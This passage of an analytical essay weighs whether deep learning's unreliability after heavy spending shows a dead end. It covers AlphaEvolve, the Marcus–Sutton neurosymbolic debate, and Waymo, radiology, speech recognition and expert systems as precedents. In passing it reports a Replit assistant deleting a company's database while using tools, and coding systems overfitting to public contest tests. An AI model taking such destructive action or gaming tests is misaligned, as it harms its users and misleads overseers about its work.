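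AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 tables in $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, according to tianpan.co's *AlphaEvolve's Architecture* (2026). Anyone can verify such a method exactly by working through the algebra.

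DeepMind's researchers tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. According to Graphcore Research's summary, *AlphaEvolve*, performance fell significantly without the evolutionary loop, and it also fell when they used only small LLMs. Tests of similar systems give more mixed evidence on how much the search helps. On one problem about packing circles into a square, *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that a simple baseline needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full system. But Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, cite work in which simple baselines did as well as elaborate evolutionary systems.

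Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edit only adjusted numbers in an existing program, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Much of the search was therefore wasted, but the waste was harmless because the evaluator kept the best program found so far.

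An evaluator protects users only from the errors it measures. Researchers rescored four systems' solutions to programming-contest problems on the contest's private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, adapting to the public tests in ways that didn't carry over to the private ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Designing a good evaluator also takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

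### Marcus's claim of vindication

In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the industry had quietly adopted his idea of neurosymbolic AI. His main example was OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets an LLM write and run Python programs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that connecting an LLM to Python is putting programs inside. He also quoted François Chollet, who considers it obvious that an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

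His strongest evidence is a chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, extra computation without tools brought smaller and smaller gains, while adding tools raised scores sharply. The chart is good evidence that tools help, but weaker evidence that symbolic reasoning does, because it doesn't separate the effects of different tools, and looking up a fact helps in a different way from running a program.

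Marcus went further in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. The code included a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do by explicit if-then rules. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." A month later Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

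Those numbers can't show why Claude Code works well. Web browsers and word processors also contain huge numbers of if-then rules, and nobody calls them intelligent. A better test would change either the model or the software around it and keep the other fixed. Rabanser and colleagues ran different models with the same software on each set of tasks, and accuracy varied widely because of the models. The software matters too, since GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 percentage points when the surrounding software changed.

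Even with a clear result, people would still disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic "in just the same way" as adding a satisfiability solver. If it is not, the industry has adopted less of Marcus's programme than he claims elsewhere.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

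The opposing view draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research. He writes that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. The breakthroughs came from general methods that could use more and more computation. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

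Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, *search* and *learning*. Marcus counts search as symbolic, so both can cite AlphaGo, which combines search with neural networks, in support of their views. They disagree about how much knowledge people should write into a system by hand. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Sutton says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

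Sutton's objection barely applies to Lean or a Python interpreter. Neither contains instructions for solving a particular problem, so someone who accepts his argument can treat them as ordinary tools, like a calculator. The LLM still has to work out what to calculate and then write the program, and it learned to do both. AlphaProof fits Sutton's lesson especially well, because it discovers its proofs through search and learning.

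AlphaGeometry's engine is closer to what Sutton warns about, because people chose its rules. Two of the problems AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve involve advanced techniques its engine lacks, such as inversion. They may be solvable without those techniques, but the solutions would be longer and harder to find. Sutton would expect this, since the knowledge people build into a program also limits what it can easily do.

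Hand-built structure can still greatly reduce the data a system needs. The same article describes a system by Jiayuan Mao that used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while Mao's hybrid needed a tenth as many. The hybrid reached 92% with a hundredth as many. This supports Marcus where examples are scarce, but Sutton's argument is about what happens as data and computation keep growing.

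Neither reading implies that LLMs are the best use of that computation. Sutton himself thinks they learn from the wrong thing, so his essay defends general methods rather than the models companies now sell.

### How the definition changes the argument

Under a narrow definition, deep learning includes only what a trained network does without outside help. AlphaGeometry2 is then evidence that deep learning fell short, at least in early 2025, because its network couldn't finish a proof alone. But the argument that unreliability after heavy spending shows a dead end would matter much less in practice. Developers could keep adding tools, and most of the money would still be useful because systems that combine networks with tools need large networks and the chips to run them.

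A broad definition also covers systems that rely mainly on a trained network and use exact tools to check or extend its output. By that definition, deep learning is still advancing, partly through the addition of tools.

Whichever definition people choose has to cover failures as well as successes. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested could search the web or change records in a booking system, and the Replit assistant was using tools when it deleted a company's database. If Claude Code's successes belong to neurosymbolic AI, these failures do too, and they are poor evidence against pure deep learning. Likewise, defenders who credit deep learning with AlphaProof can't blame an agent's mistakes on the software around the model.

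Marcus partly accepts this. With Belle, he writes that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but isn't a "magic bullet", and he calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". His criticism of the industry's spending is harder to reconcile with his claim of vindication, because if the industry's leading coding product is neurosymbolic, some of that money paid for the kind of system he recommends.

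### Where exact checks stop working

The most reliable hybrids work on problems with a formal definition of a correct answer. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than an LLM-based approach. He concedes, however, that its makers built it for a specific purpose and that a general system would have to determine on its own what each task needs.

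A person or a model also has to translate the problem into a form that the exact part can use. The exact part can't check the translation, so a wrong one may lead to a valid proof of a different theorem. When Chervonyi and colleagues had Google's Gemini translate 44 IMO geometry problems into AlphaGeometry's language, it succeeded with 33.

Airline refunds have the same weak point. If an LLM misreads a customer's email and enters "bereavement" as the reason for a refund, the amount will be correct, the payment will go out only once, and every check will pass.

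## What earlier technologies that were slow to become dependable show

Before anyone built an LLM, companies and governments spent years trying to build dependable driverless cars, software that reads medical scans, speech recognition and, in the 1980s, rule-based "expert systems". All four disappointed people who had expected them sooner. Their histories are relevant to the weakest premise in the argument from spending, its assumption about how soon a sound method should produce dependable results.

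### Driverless cars and their missed deadlines

Sergey Brin, Ford and Elon Musk all wrongly predicted when driverless cars would be available. In September 2012 Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would build a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

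Several companies abandoned their self-driving projects. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in 2022. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year, after spending more than $10 billion. In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus warned that tens of billions of dollars could prove wasted if scaling didn't produce safe driving.

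Google's own project, now called Waymo, survived. It began in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo was running in 15 American cities by September 2026. The fleet had reached 4,488 cars by November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

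Engineers class these cars as Level 4, which means they drive without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could, and none exists. Level 4 resembles an assistant that handles airline refunds without supervision, while Level 5 is closer to dependable general capability.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

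The human figures come from police reports of crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or may have met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

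The two studies disagree widely about how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS counted the whole urban area and didn't adjust for unreported crashes, which explains at least part of the gap. The choice of estimate also changes how the cities compare. Waymo's analysis found its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%, but IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

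A comparison harsh on Waymo, which neither group makes, would set Waymo's higher figure for its own cars (0.67) against IIHS's lower figure for human drivers across all cities (1.49). Waymo would still have 55% fewer injury crashes. That isn't a good estimate, because the two figures cover different years and use different definitions of an injury crash, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't come entirely from the choice of human benchmark.

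Deaths are harder to compare. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a precise result.

Critics object to the comparison with human drivers as well as to the statistics. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars, so some of the benefit may come from good automatic brakes. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall averages can be publicity that plays down unusual failures. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, a standard that Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls much too low. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were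 empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

These objections matter to a regulator deciding how safe a taxi should be, but they do less to support the claim that the technology failed, because replacing average drivers in average cars would still prevent many injuries.

The advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data* that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. That figure is based on only about three crashes, too few to show whether the cars have improved since. But Waymo has since driven 37 times as far, much of it in new places, and the estimated reduction is still above 80%.

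### Maps, extra sensors and remote staff

Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made in advance and on lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Published crash rates don't separate the contribution of the maps and lidar from that of the driving software, so they can't show how safely a Waymo would drive on an unmapped road or with cameras alone.

The cars can also request advice from people. In February 2026 Waymo told Congress that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet in the thousands, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The assistants don't steer, and a car can reject their advice. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reports that the company has compared the arrangement to the "phone-a-friend" option in a quiz show.

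Advice from remote staff takes a few seconds to arrive, which is too slow to prevent a collision with a child who runs into the road. Remote staff therefore can't explain most of the safety record, though they do help cars that would otherwise block traffic. They also can't help when the system fails to detect that it needs them.

Waymo's recent failures are partly of this kind. From 1 October 2026, its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo had already recalled about 3,900 cars in June for driving into freeway construction zones. Three of the new incidents happened three days after Waymo restricted where the cars could go to keep them away from closures.

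*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California then banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped taking passengers on freeways everywhere but continued its service on city streets. It said nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a second recall, after a car followed a police officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

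A police officer directing traffic is much like Marcus's example of a person holding a stop sign in the road. The recalls support his prediction that unusual scenes will keep causing trouble, and the repeated problems in construction zones look like a weakness that Waymo hasn't fixed. But the crash figures show that such failures can be rare enough for a system to do better than human drivers overall. Waymo could also respond by withdrawing from freeways, which only a company that controls where its product works can do.

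### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

Marcus replied in 2022 that no radiologist had been replaced. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

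Employment is an imperfect test of his prediction, because it could grow even if programs read images better than radiologists do. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to order and carry out procedures. And if software makes each scan cheaper to read, hospitals may order more scans and need just as many radiologists.

Marcus had other reasons to doubt that they would. He wrote that programs at the time sometimes mistook dirt on an image for something medical and largely ignored the patient's written history. Newer models can read text and images together, which weakens the second point.

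A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening better shows what such software can do in a clinic. Kristina Lång and colleagues published its first results in 2023, covering about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half of the women, software first rated the risk, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest ratings. In that group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers as in the other half.

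The software did well at telling the cases that need more attention from those that don't, a part of reliability where LLM agents do badly. But it replaced only the second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every scan. Seven years after Hinton's speech, the method he backed had delivered a useful product that did much less than he predicted.

### Speech recognition

Roberto Pieraccini, who has worked on spoken communication with computers for decades, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. They kept saying so every year. Bill Gates forecast at various times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini writes that meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology".

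The older systems used statistics to estimate which sequence of words had most likely produced a sound. They had already replaced programs based on linguists' rules, and they improved for years. In 2000, a defender of the method could have correctly pointed to steady progress, but a different method, neural networks, eventually made speech recognition dependable.

Those networks built on earlier work. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft kept most of an existing speech recogniser and used a neural network for the part that matched audio to speech sounds. On one test of recorded phone calls, the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. They trained the network on about 300 hours of calls that other researchers had recorded two decades earlier. The old recogniser supplied the training labels by marking which sound occurred at each moment.

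Twenty years of work on the old method therefore gave its successor data, labels, tests and most of a working system. This is good evidence that work on one method can help the next, though graphics chips that had nothing to do with speech also helped. But the successor did the same job as the old method and fitted into the old system, whereas an AI that learns in a completely different way from an LLM might be able to reuse much less of the work on LLMs.

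Speech recognition also shows how a goal can grow. Pieraccini remembers promising machines that could hold a conversation, which is harder than writing down what someone says. Better recognition was enough for transcription, but free conversation became possible only with LLMs. Pieraccini considers LLMs one of the most remarkable achievements in computing, and he expects other kinds of models to replace them eventually.

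### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, part of a 2021 report by a panel of AI researchers, recounts how the general-purpose methods of the 1960s and 1970s lost out to these hand-written rules in the 1980s.

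Some expert systems were dependable. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still worked well enough, but it was becoming harder to change.

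A new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. The number of pairs among $n$ rules is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

or about 19 million for 6,200 rules, and doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but the person adding a rule has to know which ones do.

Expert systems also failed badly outside their subject. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to describe a medical program that was told about a rusty car and diagnosed measles. People could fix any one such mistake by writing more rules, but no one could write rules for everything.

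Darpa spent about $1 billion on a programme called Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, part of it on expert systems. It cut its AI work sharply in the late 1980s, around the time the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Many of the techniques survived the cuts. Banks and insurers still use programs made of explicit rules, and Marcus points to descendants of symbolic AI in search engines, navigation systems and computer games.

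LLMs don't depend on people writing each rule, so they avoid the problem that made XCON hard to maintain. But developers who correct a model's failures one by one may face a similar problem if each correction can disturb behaviour elsewhere. People can also predict the end of a method too early. In September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT came out, the AI100 panel wrote that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end".

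### What the comparison can support

| | What people promised | Known spending | How long it took | What delivered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Ordinary passengers by about 2017 | Over $10 billion at Cruise alone | 11 years to a public service in one city | The same project, with more and more learned software |
| Radiology | Better than radiologists by 2021 | No reliable total | 7 years to a strong trial result on one task | Deep learning, with a radiologist |
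| Speech recognition | Natural conversation within a few years of the 1990s | No reliable total | Nearly 30 years | Neural networks in place of older statistics |
| Expert systems | Specialists' judgment in a program | About $1 billion in one US programme, only partly on these systems | A few years for narrow jobs, never for broad ones | Other methods, for broad jobs |

The argument that failure after heavy spending shows a dead end would have been right about some earlier technologies and wrong about others, even at their most disappointing moments. The failures looked much the same each time to the people working on them. In 1987, the argument would have been right about expert systems, at least as a route to general intelligence. In 2005, it would have been right about the speech recognisers of the time, but wrong if it implied that computers would never understand speech. In 2019, it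 would have been wrong about driverless cars on city streets, and nobody yet knows whether they will be able to drive everywhere.

These technologies mostly succeeded first at a narrow version of the job, and people often did the rest. Waymo chose the cities it served, the Swedish clinics kept one human reader for every scan, and XCON handled one company's orders. This pattern is encouraging for limited jobs such as handling refunds, but much less so for dependable general capability.

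General-purpose models differ from all four technologies in ways that could make progress faster or slower. Waymo needed extremely low error rates before it could carry its first unsupervised passenger, while an LLM can earn money from drafts that people check, so its developers can afford to work on reliability for longer. They can also run thousands of tests overnight, and an improvement in reasoning may help with many jobs at once. But it will be harder to tell when a model is good enough. Crashes are easy to recognise and police have counted them for decades, whereas most office work has no such record of how often people get it wrong.

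Four cases can't provide a base rate, the share of all slow technologies that eventually become dependable. The four aren't a random sample, and people remember successes more easily than failures. Suppose 20 of 100 slow technologies eventually succeed, and people remember all 20 but only 10 of the 80 that fail. Judging from memory, they would put the success rate at 67% (20 of 30) instead of 20%.

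The evidence on driverless cars has the same problem. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were, or might have been, serious enough to report, but without its mileage the researchers couldn't tell whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.
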